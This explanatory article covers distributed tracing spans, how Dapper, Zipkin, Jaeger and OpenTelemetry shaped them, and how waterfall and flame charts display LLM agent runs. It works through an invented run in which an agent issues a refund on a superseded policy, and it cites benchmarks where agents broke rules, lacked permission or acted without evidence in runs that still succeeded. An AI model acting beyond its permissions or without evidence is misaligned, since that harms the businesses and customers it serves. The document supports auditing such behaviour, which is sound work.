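# Distributed Tracing Spans and Waterfall Views in LLM Agent Trace Viewers

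## What traces, spans and agent runs are

Distributed tracing records the work that many programs or machines do together to answer one request. Engineers developed it for large web services, and most tools for inspecting LLM agents (programs in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out) now use it too. These tools record what an agent did as a tree of timed operations and draw the tree as a chart.

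### One request, many machines

Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, used Google's web search to explain the need for tracing. A front-end server passes a query to many hundreds of other servers, each of which searches its own piece of the index. It may also pass the query to services that choose advertisements, check spelling or look for images and news, so one search can use thousands of machines. If the results page arrives late, an engineer who sees only the total time has little way to guess where the problem is. The set of services changes from week to week, a different team maintains each one, and a machine may be slow because of another application's load.

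Ordinary logs do not help much. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes a log as a timestamped message that is not necessarily tied to any particular user's request. (OpenTelemetry is the open standard and software that most of the industry uses to produce and transport monitoring data.) The engineer would have to work out which lines, on which machines, belonged to the late search.

Tracing solves this with an identifier. The first program to handle the request creates it, and each program passes it to the next along with the call. The term for this is context propagation. Software can later gather every record with the same identifier, and together those records are the trace.

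A trace consists of spans. A span is one timed operation, such as a call to another server or a database query. In OpenTelemetry it has a name, start and end times, a status, and identifiers for itself and its trace. Most spans also hold the identifier of a parent, the span of the operation that started them. A span with no parent is the root, and it normally covers the whole request. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* has a small example with a root span named "hello" and two more named "hello-greetings" and "hello-salutations". All three share a trace identifier. The last two are siblings because both have the identifier of "hello" in their parent field. A program can rebuild the tree of spans from these identifiers alone.

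The developer decides what counts as one operation. It could be a single function, a thread or a whole operating-system process (Anand, Stolet and colleagues, 2020, *Aggregate-Driven Trace Visualizations for Performance Debugging*). The detail in a trace therefore depends on choices the developer made before the request arrived.

Developers can record more facts about a span as attributes, each with a key and a value. On the span for a web request, the key `http.request.method` might have the value "GET" and `http.response.status_code` the value 200. On a span for adding an item to a shopping cart, a developer might record the identifiers of the user, the item and the cart. A developer can also use a span link to connect two operations when one leads to the other without starting it directly, as when a request leaves a job in a queue for later.

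Span status has three possible values in OpenTelemetry. "Unset", the default, means the operation finished without an error. "Error" means something failed, such as a server returning HTTP code 500. "Ok" means a developer has explicitly marked the operation as successful, which is rarely necessary. None of these values indicates whether the operation was a good idea.

Instrumentation is the code that creates spans while a program runs. At Google, Sigelman and colleagues put nearly all of it into a few shared libraries, mainly those that handle threads and calls between machines. Applications that used these libraries produced spans without their programmers having to write tracing code or even know it was there.

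### The agent run

An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The agent program assembles a prompt from its instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the request and the tool's output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a message and no tool call.

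Every request that Codex sends contains the whole conversation so far, and each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the one before. An earlier tool result can therefore influence a later decision only if Codex copies it into the later prompt. For any model call, the record can show a reviewer at most what was in the prompt, not what else the agent "knew" from training.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one message, so a long run may exceed the limit. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. From then on the prompt no longer contains everything that came before, so a person who reads the early steps may assume the agent still has a detail that the shortening removed.

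The agent loop fits the span model fairly easily. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation system that records agent runs as OpenTelemetry-style spans. The top span covers the run. The spans below it cover the model calls and tool calls, and each has a start, an end and a record of success or failure.

### Operators and reviewers

An operator, who keeps a service working, reads a trace to find out what took time and what failed. A reviewer reads it to judge whether the agent's actions were justified, which means checking whether the agent's instructions and the information it had at that point supported each step.

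Tracing tools were developed for operators. According to Anand and colleagues, they arose from a need to understand individual requests, including which services took part, which requests caused trouble and where an error came from. Operators can largely answer such questions, including why one trace took so long, from the names, times and statuses of spans. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for system software that would manage agents, argues that conventional monitoring data shows operators what resources a system used, but records of agents must also show why an agent took an action and whether the rules allowed it.

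The two jobs overlap somewhat. Sigelman and colleagues report that the Google team that checks advertisements against policy used Dapper to find database queries that went to a master copy when a read-only copy would have worked and used fewer resources. The engineers could judge whether these queries were appropriate because the rule concerned which server a query went to, which a trace can show directly. A rule such as "refund only under the current policy" instead concerns what a document contained and what the model did with it.

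*Auditable Agents* (2026) breaks the auditor's task into parts. A defensible verdict on an agent's action has the form

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has tampered with the evidence. The times and names in a span tree go some way towards s. For ν the auditor needs the text of the policy and enough of c to apply it. Even a correct ν does not quite settle the reviewer's question, because it classifies the action, and an agent can comply by luck.

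### Sound decisions and good outcomes

A step is a sound decision if the instructions and information the agent had at that point justified it, regardless of the result. Decision analysts have long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. Ward Edwards called a decision "a bet", and a person can lose a good bet.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes that phrase and tests whether other people observe the distinction. In the first experiment, twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The mean rating of the decision was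 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the students were given the same odds both times. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The sample was small, but every student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as some evidence of a bad decision. They call knowledge that only the decision maker has "actor information". For an agent, most of it is in the prompt. A reviewer who can read the prompt for a given step has all the relevant information, as the students did, and should ignore the outcome when judging that step. A reviewer who has only span names and times has to infer the quality of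 the decision from the result, which leads to errors.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for agent testing, separating the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Agents often break rules in runs that reach the required outcome. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but 254 of those 921 broke at least one procedural rule, and some broke several. In 164 the agent lacked a necessary permission, in 126 it acted or sent a message without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited. The evidence failures are the closest to unsound decisions, and the most common of them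 was acting before the agent had the evidence it needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases (81.6%), but 36% of its completed runs broke a rule, compared with 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such runs "corrupt success".

Not every broken rule is a bad decision, though. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counted 723 violations in runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a customer-service test that checks the final database and the agent's final message. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol but reveals little about the agent's judgment. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic in its own text when its instructions required a calculator tool. This is closer to the reviewer's concern, even when the result was correct.

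Anthropic advises against tests that require a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. It suggests that grading the result is often better. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem through a loophole in the policy, a solution that failed the test as written but served the user better. This is a good objection to fixed scripts, but a weaker one to reviewing whether each step was justified, since several different approaches can pass that review. Anthropic also tells developers to read transcripts to check whether a grader has rejected a valid solution.

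### An invented refund run

In the invented run below, a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund on an order. The agent's instructions allow refunds only under the current policy. The root span, `invoke_agent`, covers the whole run, and the other seven spans are its children. Each `chat` span is one model call, and the remaining spans are tool calls. The names `invoke_agent` and `chat` come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI.

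| Span | Start to end (s) | Duration (s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | 0 to 21.0 | 21.0 | The whole run |
| `chat` | 0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | First model call: requests the order record |
| `get_order` | 4.0 to 4.3 | 0.3 | Returns the order: delivered 45 days ago, $180 |
| `chat` | 4.3 to 9.3 | 5.0 | Second model call: requests a search for the refund policy |
| `search_policy` | 9.3 to 17.3 | 8.0 | Returns a page marked "superseded" that allows refunds for 60 days |
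| `chat` | 17.3 to 19.8 | 2.5 | Third model call: decides to refund |
| `issue_refund` | 19.8 to 20.0 | 0.2 | Refunds the $180 |
| `chat` | 20.0 to 21.0 | 1.0 | Fourth model call: writes the reply to the customer |

The current limit is 30 days, on a page that the search did not return. No span reports an error.

An operator would find little to worry about here. The policy search took 8 of the 21 seconds, more than any other single step, and might be worth speeding up. The four model calls took 12.5 seconds in total. Every tool call did what the model requested.

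The agent made its mistake in the third model call. By then the prompt contained the instruction to refund only under the current policy, the order's delivery date, and a policy page labeled as out of date, but nothing that established the current limit. The agent should have searched again or passed the case to a member of staff. The first two model calls were sound, since the agent needed both the order and the policy before it could decide, and `issue_refund` correctly carried out a decision that the agent should not have made.

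If the current limit were 90 days, the customer would be entitled to the money and the run would pass a check of the shop's database. The third model call would still be just as unsound, because the agent had no way to know that the refund was allowed. If instead the limit were 30 days and nobody had marked the old policy page as superseded, the shop would lose $180 it did not owe, but the agent's decision would be reasonable given the information it had. The spans have the same names, times and statuses in all three versions.

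## How Dapper, Zipkin, Jaeger and OpenTelemetry shaped the span

The spans in the refund run follow a design from Dapper, a tracing system that Google described in 2010. Google's engineers built it to follow single requests through thousands of machines without noticeably slowing the machines. Their decisions about what to record and what to omit passed through several open-source projects into OpenTelemetry, and from there into tools for inspecting agents.

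### Systems before Dapper

Several research systems followed individual requests before Dapper did. *Pinpoint* (Chen, Fratkin and colleagues, 2002) tagged client requests as they moved through a web application and used data mining to find the components most likely to have caused failures. *Magpie* (Barham, Isaacs and colleagues, 2003), from Microsoft Research, was mainly for studying performance. It reconstructed each request's path and its use of processor, disk and network from events that the machines logged, without changing the application's source code. Logging everything reduced throughput by 18% in a simple benchmark.

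*X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) came closest to the modern span. It put a task identifier into every network message that resulted from a request, along with identifiers for the current operation and its parent. Devices that handled the messages sent reports by a separate route, and a user could rebuild the tree of operations from them. The X-Trace team conceded that a tree cannot represent several requests that merge into one, and that for many problems their tool would show the effect but not the cause. Dapper had similar weaknesses.

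### How Dapper follows a request

A tracing system has to establish which records belong to which request. It can infer this statistically from a log of messages, which requires no changes to the programs but needs a lot of data to be accurate. Or it can attach an identifier to every record, which requires changing the programs. Sigelman and colleagues chose identifiers because nearly all of Google's programs used the same few shared libraries, so changing those was enough in almost every case.

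In their example, a user's request reaches a front-end server A, which calls servers B and C. Server C has to call D and E before it can reply. Dapper handles the request as follows:

1. When the request reaches A, the Dapper library creates a root span and generates a trace identifier.
2. The library stores the trace identifier and the current span's identifier in memory that belongs to the thread handling the request. This small record is the trace context. Code that creates another span on the same thread finds the context there and records the current span as the parent.
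3. If A postpones some of the work, a different thread may carry it out. The library that schedules such work saves the context with it and restores the context when the work begins.
4. When A calls C, the library for remote calls creates a span around the call and sends the trace and span identifiers to C with the request. C's own calls to D and E then become children of A's call to C.
5. Each machine writes its spans to a local file. Background programs collect them and store them in Bigtable, Google's large-scale database, with one row for each trace and one column for each span.

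Context propagation happens in steps 2 to 4. The context is a few numbers that identify the trace and span Server C is working for, not the text in a language model's context window. Any other information Server C receives comes from the request itself.

Every identifier in Dapper is a 64-bit integer that is very likely, but not guaranteed, to be unique, so a machine can generate one without contacting a central server. A span for a remote call includes times from both the client and the server, whose clocks may disagree. Dapper's analysis tools rely on the fact that a server cannot receive a request before the client sends it, or send a reply after the client receives it, so the client's times set limits on the server's.

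Google's engineers collected trace data separately rather than having each server return it with its reply, partly because of size. Many traces had thousands of spans, while replies were often smaller than ten kilobytes, so the trace data would have been much larger than the replies and changed the network behavior the engineers wanted to measure. Some servers also reply before all the servers they have called are finished, so their replies could not include a complete record of the work. With separate collection, half of the data reached the central database within 15 seconds, though sometimes a small share took many hours.

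Dapper's core tracing code came to fewer than 1,000 lines in C++ and 800 in Java. Out of thousands of applications, only 40 in C++ and 33 in Java needed their programmers to pass the trace context along by hand. Shared libraries created the spans, so a span normally represented a call between programs, which a library can detect. A library with the same design would create spans for `search_policy` and for each model call in the refund run, but it could not detect when the agent decided to grant the refund.

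### Why Dapper kept one trace in 1,024

Creating a span took about 200 nanoseconds, and writing it to disk took longer. Sigelman and colleagues varied the share of requests that Dapper traced on a web-search cluster to measure the total effect on latency (the time a request takes) and throughput (the number of requests the cluster can handle in a given time). Web search was one of the most demanding cases because each search involves so many machines.

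| Share of requests traced | Change in average latency | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

The experimental error was 2.5% for latency and 0.15% for throughput, so the team could not distinguish the overhead of tracing 1 request in 16 from zero. The first production version traced only 1 in 1,024 across the whole company. The lower rate let developers add their own data to spans without worrying about overhead, and let machines keep trace files longer before deleting them.

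Even after sampling, Google's clusters produced more than a terabyte of trace data per day, and engineers wanted to keep it for at least two weeks. To save storage, the collection system also discarded some of the traces it received. It calculated a number between 0 and 1 from each span's trace identifier and kept the span only if the number fell below a threshold. Because all the spans in a trace share an identifier, the system kept or dropped each trace as a whole.

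New users of Dapper often worried that such low rates would interfere with their analyses. Sigelman and colleagues replied that in a busy service, a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. The arithmetic supports them. If Dapper traces a share p of requests at random, and a pattern occurs in n requests, the probability of recording it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/1,024, this is about 0.1% for a single occurrence, 63% for 1,024 occurrences and more than 99% for 5,000.

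Sampling 1 in 1,024 requests can work for an engineer who needs an example of a pattern, but someone who needs one particular request has only that chance of finding its record, however busy the service is. The Dapper team also recognized that sampling could miss important events in services with little traffic. They were introducing a scheme that aimed for a fixed number of traces per unit of time, so that a quiet service would trace a larger share of its requests. A service with only dozens of requests per second could trace all of them without too much overhead.

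The tracing delay that concerned Google hardly matters for an agent. At Dapper's measured speeds, creating the eight spans of the 21-second refund run would take about 1.4 microseconds. Storage costs still apply and depend heavily on whether the spans include text.

### Why Dapper left out payloads

Dapper recorded the name of the method that one program called on another, but not the payload (the data in the call and the reply). Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged that payloads might help explain some performance problems, but left them out because they regarded security and privacy as non-negotiable, and a payload could contain information that engineers debugging a service were not authorized to see.

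Dapper let developers add annotations to spans, either timestamped messages or key-value pairs, so people who knew the application decided what was useful and safe to record. It limited the total volume of annotations on each span to guard against accidental overlogging, and annotations could never displace the span's identifiers and times. About 70% of spans and 90% of traces had at least one annotation from an application. Only 109 applications had added custom annotations, however, so many of the annotations probably came from widely used services such as Bigtable, which labeled every request with the table name.

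Dapper spans were small as a result, averaging 426 bytes, and collecting them accounted for less than 0.01% of the network traffic in Google's production systems. Eight such spans would take up about 3.4 kilobytes, or roughly a page of plain text. If the refund agent's prompts repeat the conversation so far, as Codex's do, its four prompts alone would probably take up more than that. A Dapper-style record of the run would show that `search_policy` took eight seconds but would not contain the word "superseded".

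Google's engineers could link traces to content when they needed it. While investigating slow web searches, they took common queries from a secure log outside Dapper and used trace identifiers to match the queries to their traces. This let them list example queries that were slow for each part of the search system. The query text stayed in the log, which had its own access rules.

Traces can also help check some rules without recording any payload. The Dapper team had not planned for this use, but found that traces could show whether applications used the required level of authentication or encryption, and whether applications with sensitive data communicated with parts of the system they were supposed to avoid.

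### Performance, faults and correctness

Sigelman and colleagues reported that even their most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a large service was slow. One engineer working on the slowest web searches wrote a small library that extracted each trace's critical path, the chain of spans that determines how long the whole trace takes. Most of the slow searches had poor network performance along that path. The engineer also found inefficient query patterns caused by unintended interactions between services. Teams could often fix these patterns easily once they knew about them.

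Dapper was less good at explaining why part of a system was slow. A request might be slow only because it was waiting behind others, and its trace would not show them unless a developer had recorded the queue length. Dapper could also misattribute batched work. A program may write several requests to disk in one operation for efficiency, but each span had a single trace identifier, so only one request would appear responsible for the whole write and could seem to have used far more resources than it had. Large offline jobs fit the model badly too, since no user request starts them and somebody has to decide what a trace should represent.

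The Dapper paper concludes that engineers had used the system to find faults, but that it had generally been more useful for uncovering performance problems and understanding large systems. The paper gives no count of either kind of use, so this is the impression of a team that had run Dapper for two years, not a measured result.

Anand and colleagues later described tracing tools in almost the opposite way, as good for correctness problems in a single request but poor at explaining why it was slow. The interface probably accounts for much of the difference. A Dapper user began with a table summarizing the performance of different execution patterns, then viewed a histogram, and only then opened an individual trace. Anand and colleagues were criticizing tools that present one trace without showing whether it is typical. The correctness problems they meant appear to be errors in how services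 handled a request, which are very different from poor judgment by an agent.

Google's advertisement-checking team, Ads Review, used Dapper to check correctness. They found database queries that went to the wrong copy of the database, and they checked the traces of every new release for correct behavior and performance. These release checks revealed a number of problems, both in their own code and in shared libraries. Error reports from traced requests included the trace identifier, so an engineer could go from the error to the rest of the request. The team estimated that Dapper data helped them reduce latency about a hundredfold.

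This is good evidence that traces can support more than performance work, but the team had to add a lot to the default record. They annotated their traces with input and output sizes, status messages and other debugging information that would otherwise have gone into a log. They still could not search all these annotations quickly. In the uses Sigelman and colleagues list, the engineers checked how the service carried out its reviews, not whether it had judged particular advertisements correctly, and the second question is closer to what a reviewer would ask about an agent.

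### Zipkin and Jaeger

Twitter open-sourced Zipkin in 2012, making a Dapper-like system available outside Google. According to Twitter's *Distributed systems tracing with Zipkin*, the project began during an internal Hack Week, when engineers used the Dapper paper to build a basic tracing system for Thrift, a framework for remote calls. Zipkin attached identifiers to a sample of incoming requests and passed those identifiers to every participating service. Most of the instrumentation was in Finagle, a library that Twitter's programs shared.

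Twitter compared Zipkin to a performance profiler for a website's servers and said it had helped find unnecessary cache calls, slow database queries and wrong timeout settings. Twitter decided whether to sample a request when it arrived, before anyone could know whether something would go wrong.

Merckx, an early in-house tool at Uber, recorded the operations inside one large Python program as a tree (Uber, 2017). It lacked context propagation, meaning it did not pass identifiers to other programs, so engineers could see that a call to another service had occurred but could not follow it further. It also stored its data separately for each thread, which stopped working when Uber adopted a framework that handled many requests on the same thread.

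In 2015 Uber's engineers put tracing into TChannel, a new protocol for calls between services. Every message had room for eight-byte identifiers for the span, its parent and the trace, plus one byte for flags. Google and Twitter had each been able to rely on a widely used library for remote calls, but most of Uber's core services did not use TChannel and were written in four languages with a variety of frameworks. Uber's engineers therefore wrote tracing libraries for all four languages and built a system around them, which they named Jaeger after the German word for hunter.

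Jaeger at first used Zipkin's storage format and web interface. Uber replaced them because Zipkin's data model lacked two features that Uber's libraries already supported, key-value logging and traces that form a directed acyclic graph, in which an operation can have several predecessors, rather than only a tree. Jaeger's libraries also fetched their sampling rules from the central system, so Uber could adjust the rates as traffic changed during the day without making each service's developers guess a suitable rate.

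### OpenTracing, OpenCensus and OpenTelemetry

The Uber libraries followed OpenTracing, a common programming interface for creating spans. *Understanding the history of OpenTelemetry*, from the technical publisher Packt, dates OpenTracing to 2016. Ben Sigelman, the first author of the Dapper paper, co-created it. With a shared interface, a developer only has to add tracing to a database library once, and the library's users can send the spans to whichever tracing system they prefer.

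OpenCensus had similar aims. It came out of Google, and Microsoft and Dynatrace joined as partners (Google, 2019). In 2018, it could send data in Zipkin's format, which Jaeger could receive, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Jaeger (CNCF, 2018). But OpenCensus had its own internal data model and could only work with systems that roughly matched it.

OpenTracing and OpenCensus merged in 2019 to form OpenTelemetry. In *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far*, Sigelman and McLean (2019), the latter of whom had been the product manager for OpenCensus at Google, argued that the biggest problem with either project was the existence of the other. Developers did not know which to choose, and the work of instrumentation was shared less widely. They described OpenTelemetry as the next major version of both projects and said its main benefit was consolidation rather than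 new features. The merger left Dapper's span model largely intact.

OpenTelemetry's founders planned to stop developing OpenTracing and OpenCensus before the end of 2019, but the transition took much longer. OpenTelemetry's *Sunsetting OpenCensus* (2023) set July 31, 2023, as the date for archiving nearly all of the OpenCensus code. In March 2026, OpenTelemetry dropped its requirement that new software support OpenTracing. According to its *Deprecating OpenTracing compatibility requirements*, the relevant text will remain in the specification until at least March 2027.

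A request can also pass between organizations that use different tracing systems, so the identifiers need a common format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes one called Trace Context. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* follows it, with a trace identifier of 16 bytes and a span identifier of 8. Flags sent with the identifiers can indicate, for example, whether the trace is part of the sample. Each tracing system can also put its own identification data in a list of keys and values called trace state, so that several systems can take part in the same trace.

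### The fields of an OpenTelemetry span

The table compares the current OpenTelemetry span with the one that Dapper's engineers described in 2010.

| Field | What it contains | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A short label for a type of operation | Dapper |
| Trace and span identifiers | 16 bytes and 8 bytes | Dapper, with 8 bytes for each |
| Trace flags and trace state | Sampling information and data for particular tracing systems | Added, following W3C Trace Context |
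| Parent | The span that started this one, if any | Dapper |
| Kind | The role of the operation, such as the calling or answering side of a remote call | Added |
| Start and end times | When the operation began and finished | Dapper |
| Attributes | Keys and values | Dapper's key-value annotations |
| Events | Named moments during the span, each with a time and optional attributes | Dapper's timestamped annotations |
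| Links | Connections to other spans, in the same trace or another | Added |
| Status | Unset, Ok or Error, with an optional description for errors | Added |

Span kind became useful partly because OpenTelemetry lets the server in a remote call create its own span, with the client's span as its parent, whereas Dapper combined both machines' records in one span. If a developer does not specify a kind, it defaults to "internal".

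The interest in patterns that justified sampling also shaped the rules for span names. OpenTelemetry recommends a name that identifies a class of operations, such as `get_account`, over `get_account/42`, because a separate name for every account would prevent similar spans from being grouped by name. The account number belongs in an attribute. In the refund run, `issue_refund` is a good name, but a reviewer needs the attributes to find out which order the agent refunded and for how much.

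Links address the weakness both the X-Trace and Dapper teams reported. A span still has at most one parent, so the basic structure remains a tree. When a program combines several requests in one operation, a developer can link that operation's span to each request's span. The instrumentation has to record the link, since OpenTelemetry can't infer it afterwards.

When setting a span's status, Ok overrides Error, and Error overrides Unset. Once a developer has marked a span as Ok, later attempts to change the status should have no effect. Analysis tools should also suppress errors they would otherwise report for that span, to reduce noise from harmless errors such as a request for a page that does not exist. Libraries should normally leave setting Ok to the application's developers and operators.

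OpenTelemetry also retains the idea of deciding early which traces to keep. Its samplers, which make this decision, can consider only the information present when a program creates a span, so OpenTelemetry recommends that developers set attributes at that point. A sampler that decided when `invoke_agent` began could not consider a refund that happened 19.8 seconds later.

OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API*, from March 2026, announced that developers should record new events as logs instead of through the span. Tools will still be able to show events attached to spans, because many people rely on seeing them there. A span can lose some of its contents to size limits, much as Dapper capped annotations. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* requires software to make available the number of attributes, events and links it dropped for this reason. A reviewer whose tool displays these counts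 can tell that the record is incomplete, but not what is missing.

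## How waterfalls and flame graphs are drawn and read

A tracing tool stores a trace as a list of spans, and nearly all tools draw that list as a chart with time running from left to right and one row for each span. Engineers call it a waterfall, a swimlane view or a Gantt chart, after the bar charts used in project scheduling. Davidson, Wall and Mace (2023) examined 14 tracing tools in *A Qualitative Interview Study of Distributed Tracing Visualisation*. All of the tools used this design, but the researchers knew of no rigorous justification for it.

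### Drawing a waterfall

*A Literature-based Visualization Task Taxonomy for Gantt Charts* (Sakin and Isaacs, 2024) describes the general form of a Gantt chart, which has time on the horizontal axis and "tracks" on the vertical axis. A track can be a person, a machine or a processor, and it can hold many bars. A bar's length shows an event's duration, and lines between bars can show that one event depended on another. Trace viewers usually give every span its own row and show which span started which with the order and indentation of the rows, rather than with lines.

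A program can draw the chart from the identifiers and times in the spans:

1. Put the root span in the top row.
2. Below each span, list its children in order of start time. Finish all the descendants of one child before moving to the next child. Programmers call this depth-first order.
3. Indent each span's name according to its depth in the tree.
4. Draw the bar. If the chart is W pixels wide and the trace starts at time t₀ and lasts for T, a span that starts at s and ends at e gets a bar with

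left edge = W(s − t₀)/T

width = W(e − s)/T

T is the time from the earliest span start to the latest span end. This normally equals the root span's duration, but it is longer if a child span keeps running after the root ends.

The refund run has t₀ = 0 and T = 21.0 seconds. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, each second takes up about 48 pixels.

| Span | Left edge (pixels) | Width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
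| `invoke_agent` | 0 | 1,000 |
| `chat` (first) | 0 | 190 |
| `get_order` | 190 | 14 |
| `chat` (second) | 205 | 238 |
| `search_policy` | 443 | 381 |
| `chat` (third, decides to refund) | 824 | 119 |
| `issue_refund` | 943 | 10 |
| `chat` (fourth) | 952 | 48 |

In plain text, with one character for each third of a second, the chart looks like this:

```
invoke_agent    ===============================================================
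  chat          ============
  get_order                 =
  chat                       ===============
  search_policy                             ========================
  chat                                                              =======
  issue_refund                                                             =
  chat                                                                      ===
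```

All seven lower spans are children of the root, so they are indented equally and depth-first order matches time order. If `search_policy` had called two other services, those calls would appear directly below it, indented one step further, and the third `chat` row would move down. The vertical distance between two rows therefore does not show how much time passed between them.

To zoom in, the viewer applies the same formula with the start and length of the visible window in place of t₀ and T. In a window from 17 to 21 seconds, the bar for `issue_refund` grows from 10 pixels to 50. Zooming matters more for longer runs. In an hour-long run, one pixel would cover 3.6 seconds and the refund's bar would be about a twentieth of a pixel wide, so the viewer would have to draw it wider than its true width or omit it.

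The bars show only names and times. According to Davidson and colleagues, users typically click a span to see its attributes and annotations in a panel or dialog box. In the refund run, a user would need at least one click to see the word "superseded", if the instrumentation had recorded it.

### Flame graphs and flame charts

Many tools offer a second view that they call a flame graph. Brendan Gregg recounts in *Flame Graphs* that he invented the graph while investigating a performance problem in the MySQL database. He wanted to know which functions were using the processor. At any moment a program has a stack of active functions, each called by the one below it. Gregg first recorded every function call and drew the calls in time order. The recording slowed the program too much, and a chart of more than a few seconds was too dense to read.

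He switched to sampling, recording the stack at regular intervals. Sampling leaves gaps, so he no longer knew the order of the calls. He therefore removed time from the horizontal axis and sorted the stacks alphabetically, which brought identical functions together so that the program could merge them into one box. Each box is a function, its vertical position shows its depth in the stack, and its width shows the share of samples in which it appeared. Left-to-right order has no meaning. Some tools draw the chart upside down, with the root at the top, which is called an icicle layout.

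If a profiler sampled the refund run ten times a second, it would collect 210 samples, all of which would include `invoke_agent`. In a flame graph, the boxes above `invoke_agent` would be in alphabetical order, with `chat` appearing in 125 samples, `get_order` in 3, `issue_refund` in 2 and `search_policy` in 80. If the graph were 1,000 pixels wide, the `chat` box would take up 595 pixels, showing that model calls took about 60% of the time. That box would merge all four model calls, so an operator couldn't pick out the one in which the agent decided to refund.

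A flame chart stacks boxes like a flame graph but shows time on the horizontal axis. Gregg says it first appeared in Chrome's developer tools. A flame chart of the refund run would have only two rows, one for `invoke_agent` and one with the seven other spans side by side, while the waterfall has eight. But two children of the same parent that run at the same time would overlap, so Gregg considers a single flame chart unsuitable for programs that run several threads at once. A waterfall avoids this problem because each span has its own row.

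Tools do not use the names "flame graph" and "flame chart" consistently. Dash0, which sells a tracing tool, acknowledges that the "flame graph" in its own trace view and in similar products has time on the horizontal axis, which makes it closer to a flame chart. The "Flame Chart" tab described in Google's Android Developers documentation merges identical call stacks and has no timeline. A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent read a policy before or after it issued a refund must first check what the horizontal axis represents.

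### Self time and the critical path

The self time of a span is the part of its duration when none of its children was running:

self time = (e − s) − (time covered by at least one child)

The second term counts overlapping children once. If a parent lasts 10 seconds and two children both run from second 2 to second 8, they cover 6 seconds, not 12, and the parent's self time is 4 seconds. In a flame graph, self time is the part of a box with nothing stacked on it. In the refund run, the seven children cover all 21 seconds, so `invoke_agent` has a self time of zero. A real agent program would have a little self time, because assembling prompts and processing the model's replies takes some time.

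The critical path determines the length of the whole trace. To find it, a program can start at the end of the root span and work backward. It picks the child that finished last, moves to that child's start, picks the child that finished last before that moment, and continues to the beginning of the trace. It then repeats the process inside each child it picked. Any interval without a running child belongs to the parent.

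Sometimes only part of a span is on the critical path, so Anand, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast*, divide spans into segments using Jaeger's version of the critical path algorithm. If a database query overlaps with calls to other services, only the part of the query not hidden by the concurrent work counts toward the path.

The critical path is useful when work runs in parallel. Suppose the refund agent's first model call had requested the order and the policy search together, and the program had started both at 4.0 seconds. `get_order` would finish at 4.3 seconds and `search_policy` at 12.0, and the next model call would have to wait for both. The critical path would run through `search_policy`. `get_order` could take another 7.7 seconds without delaying the agent, so making it faster would not make the agent finish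 sooner.

The actual refund run is strictly serial, with each child starting when the previous one ends. If the children have durations d₁ to dₙ, then

T = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

and any time saved on one child shortens the run by the same amount. Every child is therefore on the critical path. For the refund run the sum is 4.0 + 0.3 + 5.0 + 8.0 + 2.5 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 21.0 seconds, so highlighting the critical path would highlight all seven children. Adding short gaps between them would put some of the root's self time on the path but would not remove any child from it.

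When an agent makes one tool call at a time, every step is usually on the critical path, because each prompt has to wait for the last tool's result. An operator can still rank the steps by duration, but the widths of the bars already show that ranking. "Critical" refers only to delay, so `issue_refund` accounts for 1% of the path even though it is the step that moved the money.

### What the charts show well in an agent run

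Slow tools are the simplest case. Cutting the policy search in the refund run from 8 seconds to 2 would shorten the run from 21 seconds to 15.

Waterfalls also help readers spot retries and work out what caused them. If two `search_policy` rows appear one after the other with no `chat` row between them, the agent program or one of its libraries probably repeated the call automatically, or the model requested two searches in one reply. If there is a `chat` row between them, the model saw the result of the first search and then requested another. A retry may not be visible if a library repeats the call inside a single span.

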